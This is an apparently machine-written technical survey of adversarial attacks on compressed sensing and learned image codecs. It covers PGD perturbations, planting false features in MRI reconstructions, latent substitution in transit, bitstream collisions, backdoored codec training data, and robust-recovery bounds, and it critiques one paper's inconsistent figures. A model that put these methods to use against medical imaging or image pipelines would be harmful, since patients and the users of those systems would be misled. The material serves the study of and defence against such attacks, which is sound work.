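# Adversarial Manipulation of Compressed Signals in Compressed Sensing and Learned Compression

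## What is a compressed signal, and where can an attacker change it?

Signal compression represents a signal, such as a photograph or a medical scan, with less data than its full list of samples. It usually happens after recording, as when a camera captures millions of pixels and software then shrinks the file. Compressed sensing, which mathematicians and engineers developed in the mid-2000s, compresses the signal during measurement, so the instrument collects only a fraction of the usual data. Learned compression still happens after recording, but neural networks replace the hand-designed software. With both methods, a computer has to rebuild the signal from the smaller set of data, which is possible only because real signals follow patterns. Adversarial manipulation means choosing a change, often one too small to see, that makes the rebuilding or a later use of its result go wrong.

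### Compressed sensing

Write the signal as a list x of n numbers. An instrument takes m measurements of it, and each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of x:

y = Ax + e

Here y holds the m measurements, the measurement matrix A (m rows, n columns) holds the weights, and e is the measurement error. In compressed sensing m is smaller than n, so there are fewer equations than unknowns, and infinitely many signals fit the same measurements, as Candès and Wakin explain in *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling* (2008). To find the right one, we also need to know that x is sparse. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) defines a sparse signal as one with very few non-zero coefficients, either as it stands or after a change of basis. Nobody knows the positions of those coefficients in advance, which is why the problem is not trivial.

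A case with three unknowns and two measurements shows how this works. Suppose the true signal is (0, 0, 2) and the instrument records x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃ without error. The measurements are then (2, 2), and every signal of the form (2 − t, 2 − t, t) fits them. Picking the candidate with the smallest sum of squares, an old habit in engineering, gives the wrong answer, (2/3, 2/3, 4/3), which has no zeros. Looking for the candidate with the fewest non-zero entries would work here, but the number of combinations to try grows very quickly with n. The usual substitute is l1 minimisation, which picks the candidate whose absolute values have the smallest sum. That sum falls as 4 − t between t = 0 and t = 2 and rises beyond t = 2, so the minimum is at t = 2, which gives the true signal (0, 0, 2).

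With this particular A, l1 minimisation recovers every signal that has a single non-zero entry, but it cannot detect when the assumption fails. The signal (2, 2, 0) produces the same two measurements as (0, 0, 2), so the method would return (0, 0, 2) for both.

Computers can solve the l1 problem efficiently even at realistic sizes, because it reduces to a linear program. Candès and Wakin took an image of about a million pixels and kept only its 25,000 largest wavelet coefficients (wavelets describe an image as coarse shapes plus progressively finer detail). They then used l1 minimisation to recover this reduced image exactly from 96,000 suitably scrambled measurements, roughly four per non-zero coefficient. Mathematical guarantees establish when such recovery succeeds and how much errors can distort the result.

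Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is the application that will recur most often. An MRI scanner does not record pixels. It records spatial frequencies, that is, how strongly the image varies in each direction and at each fineness of detail, and radiologists and engineers call this collection of frequencies k-space. According to Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, a fully sampled scan would take several hours, against the few minutes that patients typically spend in the machine. Scanners therefore skip most of k-space, and A becomes a Fourier transform with many of its rows missing. The crudest reconstruction fills the gaps with zeros and inverts the transform, which leaves visible artefacts. A better one searches for the image x that minimises

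½‖y − Ax‖² + λR(x)

The first term keeps the image consistent with the measurements. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises images that look implausible, for instance by adding up the absolute values of their wavelet coefficients. Newer methods use a neural network trained on past scans for part or all of this work.

An attacker can change the measurements through the error e. Candès and Wakin explicitly allow e to be deterministic, so it can be a value the attacker chooses as well as the thermal noise engineers usually have in mind. In the small example, adding 0.2 to the first measurement changes the l1 answer from (0, 0, 2) to (0.2, 0, 2).

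### Learned codecs

A learned codec starts from a complete image. Most later codecs build on the design in *End-to-end Optimized Image Compression* (Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli, 2016). Its encoder is a neural network that passes the image through three rounds of filtering, downsampling and normalisation. The output, called the latent, is an array of numbers such as 2.7 or −0.2. The codec rounds each number to the nearest integer, here 3 and 0, which permanently discards information. A probability model, fitted during training, assigns a probability to every possible integer at every position. A lossless entropy coder uses these probabilities to pack the integers into a bitstream, giving likely values few bits and unlikely ones many. The decoder unpacks the integers using the same probability model, and a second network turns them back into pixels.

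Training adjusts all these parts together so as to minimise

L = R + λD

where R is the expected number of bits and D is the distortion, in the simplest case the mean squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstruction. A large λ buys fidelity with a longer bitstream. Ballé and colleagues trained a separate codec for each value of λ on 6,507 photographs. They had to get around one technical obstacle: rounding is a staircase function, flat almost everywhere, so it gives no gradient (no indication of which direction reduces the loss). During training they replaced it with random noise of the same width as a stair. An attacker who works with gradients meets the same staircase and can use the same trick.

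The loss is an average over ordinary photographs, so it doesn't limit what the codec does with an image that is very close to an ordinary one but that no camera would produce. Most attacks on learned codecs exploit this gap.

Sender and receiver must compute exactly the same probabilities from their shared model. Small floating-point differences between two devices can throw the entropy decoder out of step with the bitstream (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026, *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*). Everybody who wants to exchange files therefore needs the same trained model, so an attacker has it too. The clearest case is JPEG AI, which the JPEG committee describes as the first international image coding standard based on end-to-end learning. Its core part appeared in 2025. The standard's prescribed decoder includes the network weights, according to *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity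 Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025).

*Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) notes that the JPEG AI standard does not strictly specify the encoder, so a manufacturer may ship its own. An attacker altering images before compression may have to guess at the exact encoder. However, the standard's reference software includes an encoder and training scripts, and many products will probably stay close to that encoder.

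### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker chooses for its effect, unlike random noise. Researchers mostly measure its size with one of two norms. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes and reflects their total energy. The l∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. In an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, shifting 10,000 values by 0.01 each gives an l2 size of 1 and an l∞ size of 0.01, while changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. With an l∞ budget, the attacker can change every pixel slightly, whereas an l2 budget allows strong changes to a few pixels.

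A budget also means little unless we know the space it applies to. Buğday and colleagues allowed each k-space value to change by at most 10⁻⁶, while attacks on learned codecs commonly allow each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 or 16/255. K-space values and pixels have different scales, so these limits can't be compared directly.

The standard way of finding a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Control Your View*, give the update for the l∞ budget as

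new δ = clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

where g is the gradient, which shows how the attacker's objective would respond to a slight increase in each pixel value, and α is the step size. Take three pixels on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and suppose that δ currently stands at (7, −3, −8) and the gradient is (0.4, −0.01, −2.1). Only the signs count, so the attacker adds (2, −2, −2) and gets (9, −5, −10). Two of these values break the budget. Clipping brings them back, and the new perturbation is (8, −5, −8). The attacker recomputes the gradient at that point and goes on. In *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026), Liang, Pun and Lin ran 400 such steps with a budget of 16/255 and a step of 2/255.

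Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the target, including its weights. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge for the whole system or for a stated part of it, such as a defence in front of the codec. Some authors call the partial case gray-box. An adaptive attack takes account of the defence it faces. Most work on learned codecs assumes white-box access, which for public standards seems right only on the encoder side, as noted above.

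*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Most work on learned codecs assumes white-box access, which is reasonable for a public standard, with some doubt about the encoder."*

There is less evidence on black-box attacks. In *NIC-RobustBench*, Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2026) tried two well-known methods that only query the codec and observe its output, and found negligible damage. Both methods came from work on image classifiers, so one designed for codecs might do more damage. Lu and colleagues also point to transfer, in which an attacker computes the perturbation on their own codec and hopes it works on the target.

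Two scores measure the damage. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), for pixels on the 0–255 scale, is 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE) decibels (dB), where MSE is the mean squared difference between two images. An error of 1 in every pixel gives a PSNR of about 48 dB, and an error of 16 gives about 24 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, and reaches 1 for identical images. Both average over the whole picture, so a small but important change barely affects either score. Buğday and colleagues altered k-space so that a false white line appeared in brain scans. For one of their two networks, the altered reconstructions still had a mean SSIM of 0.98 against the clean ones.

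### Points of entry and goals

The raw signal is the easiest place for an attacker to interfere. Anyone who uploads a picture to a website that compresses it can do this, and so can anyone who supplies pictures that others will upload. Liang, Pun and Lin assume that the attacker alters the image, a trusted third party compresses it, and nobody can change the latent afterwards. In MRI, the raw signal is the patient's body, so an attacker would have to change the measurements instead, through the scanner's software or the archive that stores its data.

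To change the compressed signal, an attacker needs access to a point on the path between sender and receiver, such as a relay, a storage server or a compromised network device. Xi and Zhu (2025), in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*, study wireless systems that transmit a latent in place of the original data. Their attacker intercepts the latent and substitutes another, without changing the encoder or the decoder, so that a picture of a cat arrives as a picture of a tiger. This is possible because the codec is public and the receiver doesn't check whether the latent is authentic. If the receiver verified a cryptographic signature, the attacker could still block the message but could not pass off a substitute.

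An attacker can also corrupt the trained model before anyone uses it. Lu and colleagues describe backdoor attacks in which the attacker plants a hidden trigger in some of the training data, and the finished codec works normally until an image contains that trigger. A supplier of training data or pretrained weights could do this. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) considers a related case in which the victim trains a different model on decompressed images. The attacker publishes a poisoned dataset as valid bitstreams but does not control the victim's decoder or training method.

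Attackers also differ in their goals. The simplest is to make the decoded image differ from the original as much as the perturbation budget allows. Another is to make the compressed file larger, which would cost a storage or network operator money even if the picture looked fine. Bychkov and colleagues express this goal as maximising the bit rate, in bits per pixel. A third goal is to mislead software that reads the decoded image. With a budget of 8/255 and no defence in place, Liang, Pun and Lin cut the accuracy of a classifier run on the decoded images to 0.4%.

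Changing the meaning of the output seems to be the most worrying goal, because it can still look normal. The tiger and the false line in the brain scan are both examples. In *Control Your View*, the receiver sees a picture the attacker chose, and neither sender nor receiver knows about the attack. *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes an attack that makes two images with different content compress to the same bitstream. The attack has no perturbation budget, so the altered image can be visibly distorted by any amount.

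## How does changing the compressed signal differ from changing the raw signal?

A change to the raw signal has to pass through compression before it can affect the reconstruction, while a change to the compressed signal skips that step. In the simplest case of linear measurements, the raw-signal attacker is not weaker, even though compression can discard part of a raw-signal change. In other cases, which attacker is stronger depends heavily on how one sets their two budgets.

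### Linear measurements

If an attacker adds d to the signal x, the instrument records A(x + d) = Ax + Ad, so the decoder's input changes by Ad. If the attacker instead adds h directly to the measurements, the decoder's input changes by h.

Assume that the rows of A are orthonormal: each row has length 1 and any two are perpendicular. In matrix terms, AAᵀ = I, where Aᵀ is A with its rows turned into columns. The Fourier matrix of a simple MRI scan with one receiver coil has this property when scaled in the usual way (for complex numbers, Aᵀ must also flip the sign of the imaginary parts). Whatever h the measurement attacker has in mind, the raw-signal attacker can choose d = Aᵀh. Then

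Ad = AAᵀh = h

‖d‖² = hᵀAAᵀh = ‖h‖²

where ‖·‖ is the l2 norm. So d produces exactly the change h and is exactly as long. In the other direction, Ad is never longer than d, so the raw-signal attacker cannot do better either. With equal l2 budgets, both attackers can hand the decoder exactly the same altered measurements. Taking fewer measurements gives no protection here against an attacker who knows A.

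A random d changes the measurements much less. The rows of A span only m of the n dimensions, while a random change spreads its energy evenly over all n. On average, m/n of its squared length survives, so its length shrinks to about √(m/n) of the original, or 0.32 with one measurement for every ten samples. Random noise added directly to the measurements keeps its full length. An engineer who tests a system only with random noise would therefore find the measurements about three times as sensitive as the raw signal, although an attacker could do equal damage at either point.

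Unlike the measurement attacker, the raw-signal attacker can also change the signal without changing the measurements, as when (2, 2, 0) replaces (0, 0, 2) in the three-number example from the previous section. Whether this counts as an attack depends on what the reconstruction should show. It should show x + d if someone has altered the object in front of the instrument, but x if the attacker has tampered with a digital copy. The choice between them hardly matters for small budgets, since the errors measured against x and x + d differ by at most ‖d‖.

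### What breaks the equality

Most matrices used in practice do not have orthonormal rows. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks signals along different directions. To produce a change h along a direction with singular value s, the raw-signal attacker needs a d of length ‖h‖/s, which is large when s is small. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest is the condition number, which is large for a badly conditioned matrix.

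*Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (Raj, Bresler and Li, 2020) gives an example in which the signal is two numbers. The instrument records the first number unchanged and multiplies the second by a small factor r, which the decoder undoes by dividing by r. Suppose r is 0.01 and an attacker adds 0.1 to the second number. If the attacker does this to the signal, the instrument shrinks the change to 0.001 and the decoder restores it to 0.1. If the attacker does it to the measurement, the decoder turns the 0.1 into 10.

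Raj and colleagues used this example to criticize an earlier study by Antun and colleagues, who searched for harmful changes to the image and passed them through A. They also objected that when some rows of A depend on others, no change to the raw signal can produce certain measurements. For example, two detectors that record the same quantity will always agree however someone alters the signal, but an attacker with access to the measurements can make them disagree. Their third objection was that an error in A itself, as in a badly calibrated scanner, also appears as a change to the measurements, and a search limited to images may miss it.

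These are good reasons to search among the measurements, but they don't show that the measurement attacker is always stronger. In their main experiments, Raj and colleagues used random Gaussian matrices with a condition number of about 2, and matrices built from cosine waves with condition numbers of 8.9 and 7.9. None comes close to the extreme example. They also gave the Gaussian entries a variance of 1/m. For 100 measurements of a 784-pixel image, the standard estimate for random matrices then puts the singular values between roughly 1.8 and 3.8. All exceed 1, so A enlarges every change that it does not erase. With equal l2 budgets, the raw-signal attacker could then produce every change in the measurements that the measurement attacker could, and larger ones too.

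Switching from the l2 norm to the l∞ norm breaks the equality even when the rows are orthonormal. Imagine one measurement that adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 1/100. This row has length 1. If the attacker raises every pixel by 0.01, the measurement rises by

10,000 × (1/100) × 0.01 = 1.0

With an l∞ budget of 0.01 on the measurement itself, the attacker could move it by only 0.01, a hundred times less. The gap disappears in the l2 norm, because 10,000 changes of 0.01 have an l2 size of 1.0, the same as the change they cause in the measurement. A bound in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) implies that when each of n inputs may move by ε, the output of a linear map can move by at most ε√n times the map's largest singular value. The example reaches that limit.

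The advantage can also go the other way. Suppose an attacker changes each of the 10,000 frequency values in the full Fourier transform of a 10,000-pixel image by 0.01, aligning the waves so that they all peak at the same pixel. That pixel changes by 1.0, from black to white. An attacker who may change each pixel by only 0.01 could not do this. An l∞ budget on the pixels therefore allows faint changes across the whole picture, while the same budget on the frequencies allows a bright spot.

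Pixel values are also bounded. A black pixel cannot get darker, so if half of the 10,000 pixels in the averaging example are black, the attacker can lower the measurement by only 0.5. Measurements have a much wider range, limited by detector saturation and the values the file format can store.

Rounding in a learned codec affects an attacker who edits the raw signal differently from one who edits the compressed signal. A raw change that shifts a latent value from 2.7 to 2.6 has no effect on the rounded value, because both round to 3, but a shift from 2.51 to 2.49 turns the 3 into a 2. The raw-signal attacker can therefore look for values near a rounding threshold and flip them with very small shifts. An attacker who edits the latent after rounding, for instance in transit, can change any value but only in whole steps, so a budget below one step allows no change.

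Learned encoders are nonlinear, so no single matrix A describes them. But for small changes to a given image, the matrix of the encoder's derivatives plays the role of A before rounding. Its singular values vary from image to image, and an attacker can look for directions that it stretches.

### Changing a picture before or after JPEG

In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on image classifiers made before and after compression, and also tested ordinary attacks on uncompressed images. For an image x and compression C, the classifier receives C(x + d) if the attacker adds a perturbation d before compression, and C(x) + h if the attacker adds a perturbation h afterward. They concluded that compressing the image before the attack makes the classifier more vulnerable.

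They used JPEG and two simpler methods that keep only the main patterns in an image. They tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on the larger ImageNet collection. Besides PGD, they ran the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full budget in a single step, in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.

In the main example, ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer classifier, correctly classified 79.3% of CIFAR-100 images without an attack. FGSM alone cut accuracy to 23.4%, JPEG followed by FGSM cut it to 8.5%, and FGSM followed by JPEG cut it to 45.9%.

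Evans and colleagues attribute the drop to what they call decision space reduction. Each image has a region of similar images around it that the classifier still assigns to the correct class, and they argue that compression shrinks this region. To test this, they took 100 correctly classified images and drew a flat grid of 61 × 61 points around each one. One axis followed the gradient of the classifier's loss, and the other followed a random perpendicular direction. They then compressed every point at five JPEG quality levels, from 95 down to 10. As quality fell, the classifier got fewer points right, and its average margin (the score of the correct class minus the best score of any other class) also fell. The share of points with a negative margin rose, but this is practically the same result as the fall in correct points, because a negative margin means a wrong answer.

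The evidence has several problems. The first is that "compressed" here refers to the decoded picture, C(x), not the JPEG file, because the classifiers take pixels as input. The attacker in C(x) + h therefore changes the pixels of an image that has already lost some detail, which requires access between the decoder and the classifier. The paper motivates its setting with social media platforms that compress uploads, but somebody who uploads a picture acts before that compression. The relevant order for them is C(x + d), in which JPEG raised accuracy in the paper's own test.

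The grid measurements have the same difficulty. The team changed the image before compressing it, so they measured the shrinking region for C(x + d) but used it to explain the damage from C(x) + h. The grid extends only 0.35 from the image along each axis, while an FGSM change of 0.03 per value on a CIFAR image has an l2 length of about 1.7. The results may therefore still be compatible, because JPEG could somewhat reduce the classifier's confidence near the original image and still remove much of a larger perturbation. In that case, a smaller correct region on the grid would not show which attack order is worse.

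Rounding is a simpler explanation for the order effect. JPEG rounds an image's frequency values, which can remove some or all of a change made before compression, while a change made after decoding reaches the classifier intact. The later change can also produce pictures that no JPEG file of that quality would decode to. The FGSM attacker also did not account for the later JPEG step, so the 45.9% is weak evidence of how an adaptive attack would perform.

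The numbers themselves do not agree. Evans and colleagues report the ResNet-18 comparison on CIFAR-100 in three places:

| Where the figures appear | Stated budget ε | Accuracy after FGSM | Accuracy after JPEG, then FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 0.03 for FGSM | 23.4% | 8.5% |
| Main results table | 0.03 for FGSM | 10.03% | 8.46% |
| Test of several budgets | 0.04 | 22.80% | 19.50% |
| Test of several budgets | 0.06 | 10.03% | 8.46% |

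Compression appears to lower the classifier's accuracy by 15 percentage points in the main text, but by 1.6 in the main results table. The main text's 23.4% for the original image is close to the result for a budget of 0.04 in the test of several budgets, and its 8.5% for the compressed image matches the result for 0.06. The 15-point difference may therefore come from comparing a weaker attack on the original image with a stronger one on the compressed image. The same test also contradicts the team's statement that the gap widens as the budget grows, because for FGSM it narrows from 3.9 points at 0.02 to 0.7 at 0.08.

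Elsewhere it is hard to tell which budgets the team used. They say the budgets were identical across settings, but their listed defaults differ. FGSM has a budget of 0.01 on original images and 0.02 after JPEG. PGD has a budget of about 0.008 with five steps on original images, and 0.02 with ten steps after JPEG.

The reported PSNR values allow a partial check of the attack budgets. FGSM moves every pixel by ε, so its PSNR should be about −20 · log₁₀(ε) for pixels between 0 and 1. A budget of 0.06 gives 24.4 dB, close to the 24.2 dB listed for FGSM on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. The table lists 29.7 dB for JPEG followed by FGSM, which corresponds to a budget of at most about 0.033. This mismatch favours the paper's result, because JPEG followed by FGSM reduced accuracy to 13.1% with the smaller budget, while plain FGSM reduced it to 18.7%. On ImageNet, the PSNR listed for plain FGSM is 14.5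 dB, which implies a budget of about 0.19. That is far above any budget in the list of settings, so either the budget or the PSNR must be wrong.

The results for PGD, the stronger attack, support the claim less. On CIFAR-10, PGD alone reduced the accuracy of both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 to zero, so adding compression could not reduce it further. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's accuracy was 0.01% under PGD alone and 4.73% when JPEG came first, so compression made the attack slightly weaker. The results for a large vision transformer do support the claim. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 14.5% under PGD alone to 3.7% when JPEG came first, at almost the same PSNR.

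In the most useful comparison, Evans and colleagues tested six classifiers that their developers had trained to resist attacks, and they state a single attack budget of 8/255. Applying JPEG first lowered accuracy by a further 4.5 to 8.8 points for every model, under both FGSM and PGD. They do not report how these models perform on compressed images without an attack. On ImageNet, JPEG alone at quality 25 cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.1% to 66.3%, so ordinary loss of detail could account for much of the further drop. A fairer test would count only images that the classifier still recognises after compression and would use budgets small enough that PGD does not reduce accuracy to zero.

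The paper also offers a mathematical argument. Let m be the margin on the compressed image, and let L_f and L_C be Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast the outputs of the classifier and the compressor can change as their inputs change. The proposition states that the robust radius r, the distance to the nearest change that alters the classifier's answer, satisfies

r ≤ m / (L_f · L_C)

The inequality is reversed. A limit on the rate of change guarantees that the answer stays the same for at least some distance, so the argument yields r ≥ m / (L_f · L_C), apart from a constant factor. For example, if the margin at distance t from the image is 1 + 0.1 · sin(100t), it changes at a rate of up to 10, so the proposition implies a wrong answer within distance 1/10. But the margin never falls below 0.9, so there is no wrong answer at any distance. JPEG also has no finite L_C, because it rounds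 and its output jumps at each rounding threshold. The corrected inequality shows only that a smaller margin weakens the guarantee, not that the classifier has become easier to fool.

The experiments make it plausible that classifiers are somewhat easier to attack on degraded pictures, but they do not show that changing a compressed file does more damage than changing the original image.

### Comparing budgets across spaces

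In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) attacked JPEG's frequency coefficients, the numbers that a JPEG file stores. They ran PGD on those coefficients under an l∞ budget and converted the result back into pixels for the classifier. This is closer to changing a compressed signal than editing a decoded picture is. Evans and colleagues describe attacks on compressed representations as previously unexplored, but this attack came before their work.

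They also warned that comparisons between types of perturbation require a careful choice of ε. A follow-up paper by largely the same team, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), contains figures that illustrate the problem. The team trained classifiers to resist each attack and recorded the best accuracy they could reach on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This was 84.6% with an ε of 1 on the pixels (on the 0–255 scale), but 34.8% with an ε of 1 on the JPEG coefficients. An ε of 1 on the coefficients did roughly as much damage as an ε of 16 on the pixels, at which accuracy was 40.1%, so comparing the two attacks at equal ε would greatly exaggerate how fragile JPEG coefficients are.

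The team therefore chose a separate range of budgets for each attack so that the attacks would have similar effects on these specially trained classifiers. They then scored other classifiers on a scale where 100 means matching the trained ones. At these comparable budgets, an ordinary, undefended ResNet-50 had almost no resistance to either attack, scoring 2.7 against the pixel attack and 1.8 against the JPEG attack.

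In compressed sensing, it often makes sense to limit the size of the perturbation to the measurements, because that is where noise enters the equation y = Ax + e. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, fix a maximum l2 size for e and search for the e that causes the largest reconstruction error. The classical guarantees for sparse recovery also bound the error in terms of the size of e, so the error found by the search can be compared directly with them. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) divides the l2 size of the perturbation by that of the k-space data, so the resulting percentage doesn't depend on the units in which a scanner records its data.

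A claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies the perturbation budget's norm and scale, and whether the budget applies to the raw or compressed signal.

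## How much damage can altered measurements do to sparse recovery?

With a suitable measurement matrix, the error of l1 minimisation grows at most in proportion to the size of the change in the measurements, even if an attacker chose that change. However, this limit applies to the total error across the signal, and an attacker can concentrate that error in one place.

### The stable recovery theorem

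In the three-number example, (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) gave the same measurements, so no decoder could tell them apart. To withstand errors, a matrix must also keep the measurements of clearly different sparse signals well apart. The restricted isometry property expresses this. The isometry constant δₖ of a matrix A is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₖ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖x‖²

holds for every x with at most k non-zero coefficients, where ‖·‖ is again the l2 norm. A constant of 0.2 means that A changes the length of such a signal by at most about 11%. The difference between two k-sparse signals can have 2k non-zero coefficients, so the constant of order 2k determines how well A separates them.

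Candès, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, studied a decoder that considers every signal whose measurements lie within an l2 distance ε of y, and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the measurement error e is no longer than ε, the reconstruction x̂ satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C₀ · ‖x − xₖ‖₁ / √k + C₁ · ε

Here xₖ keeps the k largest coefficients of x and sets the rest to zero, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The first term is zero for an exactly k-sparse signal. The constants depend only on how closely A preserves lengths. Candès and colleagues obtained 8.77 for C₀ and 12.04 for C₁ when the isometry constant of order 4k is 0.2.

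Candès (2008), in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*, improved these estimates. His version needs only a constant δ of order 2k below √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Peterson, in *A Compressed Introduction to Compressed Sensing*, follows the proof step by step, and it leads to

ρ = √2 · δ / (1 − δ)

C₀ = 2(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

C₁ = 4√(1 + δ) / ((1 − δ)(1 − ρ))

Peterson's notes have 1 − δ under the square root, but the steps of the proof give 1 + δ. Setting δ = 0.2 gives ρ = 0.354, C₀ = 4.19 and C₁ = 8.47.

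Suppose a signal has an l2 length of 50, its 100 largest coefficients hold almost all of that, and the absolute values of the others add up to 2. An attacker changes the measurements by 0.5, about 1% of their length. With ε set to 0.5, the error is at most

4.19 × 2/10 + 8.47 × 0.5 ≈ 5.1

or about 10% of the signal. Nearly all of this bound comes from the attack.

The proof limits the length of e but assumes nothing about how e arose. The true signal and the reconstruction both fit y to within ε, so their measurements differ by at most 2ε. The reconstruction also has the smaller sum of absolute values, so most of the difference between the two signals lies in a few coefficients. Multiplying by A can't shrink such a difference much, so the difference must be small. The bound therefore holds even if an attacker knows A, the signal and the decoder.

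But someone has to choose ε, and a value based on thermal noise gives no guarantee against a larger attack. A large ε reduces accuracy even when there is no attack. In the three-number example with clean measurements (2, 2), a decoder with ε = 0.1 returns (0, 0, 1.93), because it can shrink the signal and still match the measurements to within ε.

The guarantee also depends on the scale of A. With orthonormal rows, as in the simple MRI scan of the previous section, a single bright pixel keeps only √(m/n) of its length in the measurements. To satisfy the restricted isometry property, one has to multiply the measurements by √(n/m), which enlarges the attack by the same factor. Taking fewer measurements therefore weakens the guarantee. For a scan that records a tenth of the frequencies, the factor is 3.2, so an isometry constant of 0.2 after rescaling would allow an error of about 27 times the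 original change.

### Limits for every decoder

Suppose the decoder already knows which k coefficients are non-zero and only has to find their values by least squares. If the smallest singular value of the corresponding k columns is s, an attacker who changes the measurements by a vector of length ε along the matching left singular vector causes an error of length ε/s in the coefficients. For example, if there are two columns of length 1 with an inner product of 0.99, they point in almost the same direction and s is 0.1. A change of length 0.1 can then raise one coefficient by about 0.71 and lower the other by the same amount.

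An isometry constant of 0.2 means that s is at least 0.89, which rules out such columns and limits the error to 1.12ε. The bound for l1 minimisation is higher, at 8.47ε, but is also a fixed multiple of ε. Candès and colleagues therefore argued that no method can do fundamentally better against arbitrary changes of this size.

The textbook chapter *Introduction to Compressed Sensing* proves a limit for decoders that don't have the positions of the nonzero entries. Suppose an attacker can change the measurements of either of two k-sparse signals to the midpoint between their measurements. The decoder receives the same input for both signals, so its error on at least one of them must be at least half the distance between the signals. In the three-number example, (1, 0, 0) gives the measurements (1, 0), and (0, 0, 0.6) gives (0.6, 0.6). A change of length 0.36 turns either set of measurements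 into (0.8, 0.3). Any answer is at least 0.58 away from one of the two signals, so no decoder can guarantee an amplification below about 1.6. The argument doesn't depend on how the decoder works, so it also applies to a neural network that has to handle all k-sparse signals.

### A few measurements changed by any amount

An attacker who controls three sensors in a network can make them report anything, so there is no useful bound ε on the size of the change. In that case, it makes more sense to limit the number of altered measurements, q.

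Exact recovery is possible whichever q measurements an attacker alters if and only if Az has more than 2q non-zero entries for every non-zero difference z between two candidate signals. To see why this is necessary, suppose two different signals have measurements that differ in at most 2q places. If the first signal is the true one, the attacker can change half of those places to match the second. If the second is true, the attacker can change the other half to match the first. Both cases produce the same y, so exact recovery is impossible. Conversely, if two different signals can both explain y with at most q altered measurements each, their measurements differ in at most 2q places, which violates the condition.

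*Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to all signals. Compressed sensing can't meet it in that form, because when m is smaller than n, some non-zero z gives Az = 0. If the signal is known to be k-sparse, the condition has to hold only for differences between two k-sparse signals, which have at most 2k non-zero coefficients. For a random Gaussian matrix, a non-zero combination of 2k columns can be zero in at most 2k − 1 rows, so the condition becomes 2q ≤ m − 2k. With 100 measurements and 10 non-zero coefficients, an exhaustive search could in principle tolerate 40 altered measurements.

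A practical decoder treats the corruption e as a second sparse signal. Since

y = Ax + e = [A I] · (x, e)

where I is the identity matrix, it can look for the pair (x, e) that fits y and has the smallest total of absolute values. If the wide matrix [A I] has the restricted isometry property for k + q non-zero entries in place of k, the theorem above applies to the pair. Small noise on all measurements then causes an error proportional to that noise, however large the q gross changes are. This fails if a column of A has only one non-zero entry, because that coefficient then looks exactly like a corrupted measurement.

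If three detectors record a single number as 1, 1 and 9, least squares gives the average, 3.67. The l1 decoder returns 1, even if the third reading is 9,000. But readings of 1, 1 and 0 produce a tie, because a true value of 1 with one corrupted detector and a true value of 0 with two corrupted detectors both give a combined l1 norm of 2 for the signal and corruption. Giving the signal less weight than the corruption breaks the tie in favour of 1. In *Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming*, Candès and Randall (2006) studied the same mixture of a few gross errors and small errors everywhere, for matrices with at least as many rows as columns. They showed that convex programs can recover the signal almost as accurately as if the gross errors were absent.

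When the 2q condition fails, some information may still be recoverable. Halder and colleagues give an example with five unknown numbers, where s is the average of the first three and t is the average of the other two. The five measurements are s, t, s + t, s and t, and an attacker may alter one of them. Nobody can recover the five numbers from these measurements, but both averages can be recovered. If the two readings of s disagree, one of them was altered, so the other three measurements are correct and subtracting t from s + t gives s.

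Their general result identifies the information that no attack on q measurements can destroy. It consists of exactly those weighted sums of the signal's entries that the remaining measurements determine no matter which 2q measurements are removed. In a small computer network with one falsified path measurement, the values of two links and the sum of three others were still recoverable.

How much of the signal survives depends heavily on the matrix. With a Gaussian matrix, the whole signal survives if the number of altered measurements, q, is at most (m − n)/2, where m is the total number of measurements and n is the signal length. Beyond that limit, none of it survives. Halder and colleagues also tested measurements that each read one randomly chosen coefficient of a cosine transform. A coefficient is safe only if more than 2q measurements read it. With 3,600 measurements of a signal of length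 512, nine altered measurements left no coefficient safe, whereas with a Gaussian matrix of the same size the whole signal would survive 1,544. Gaussian measurements mix all the coefficients, so each measurement helps to check the others.

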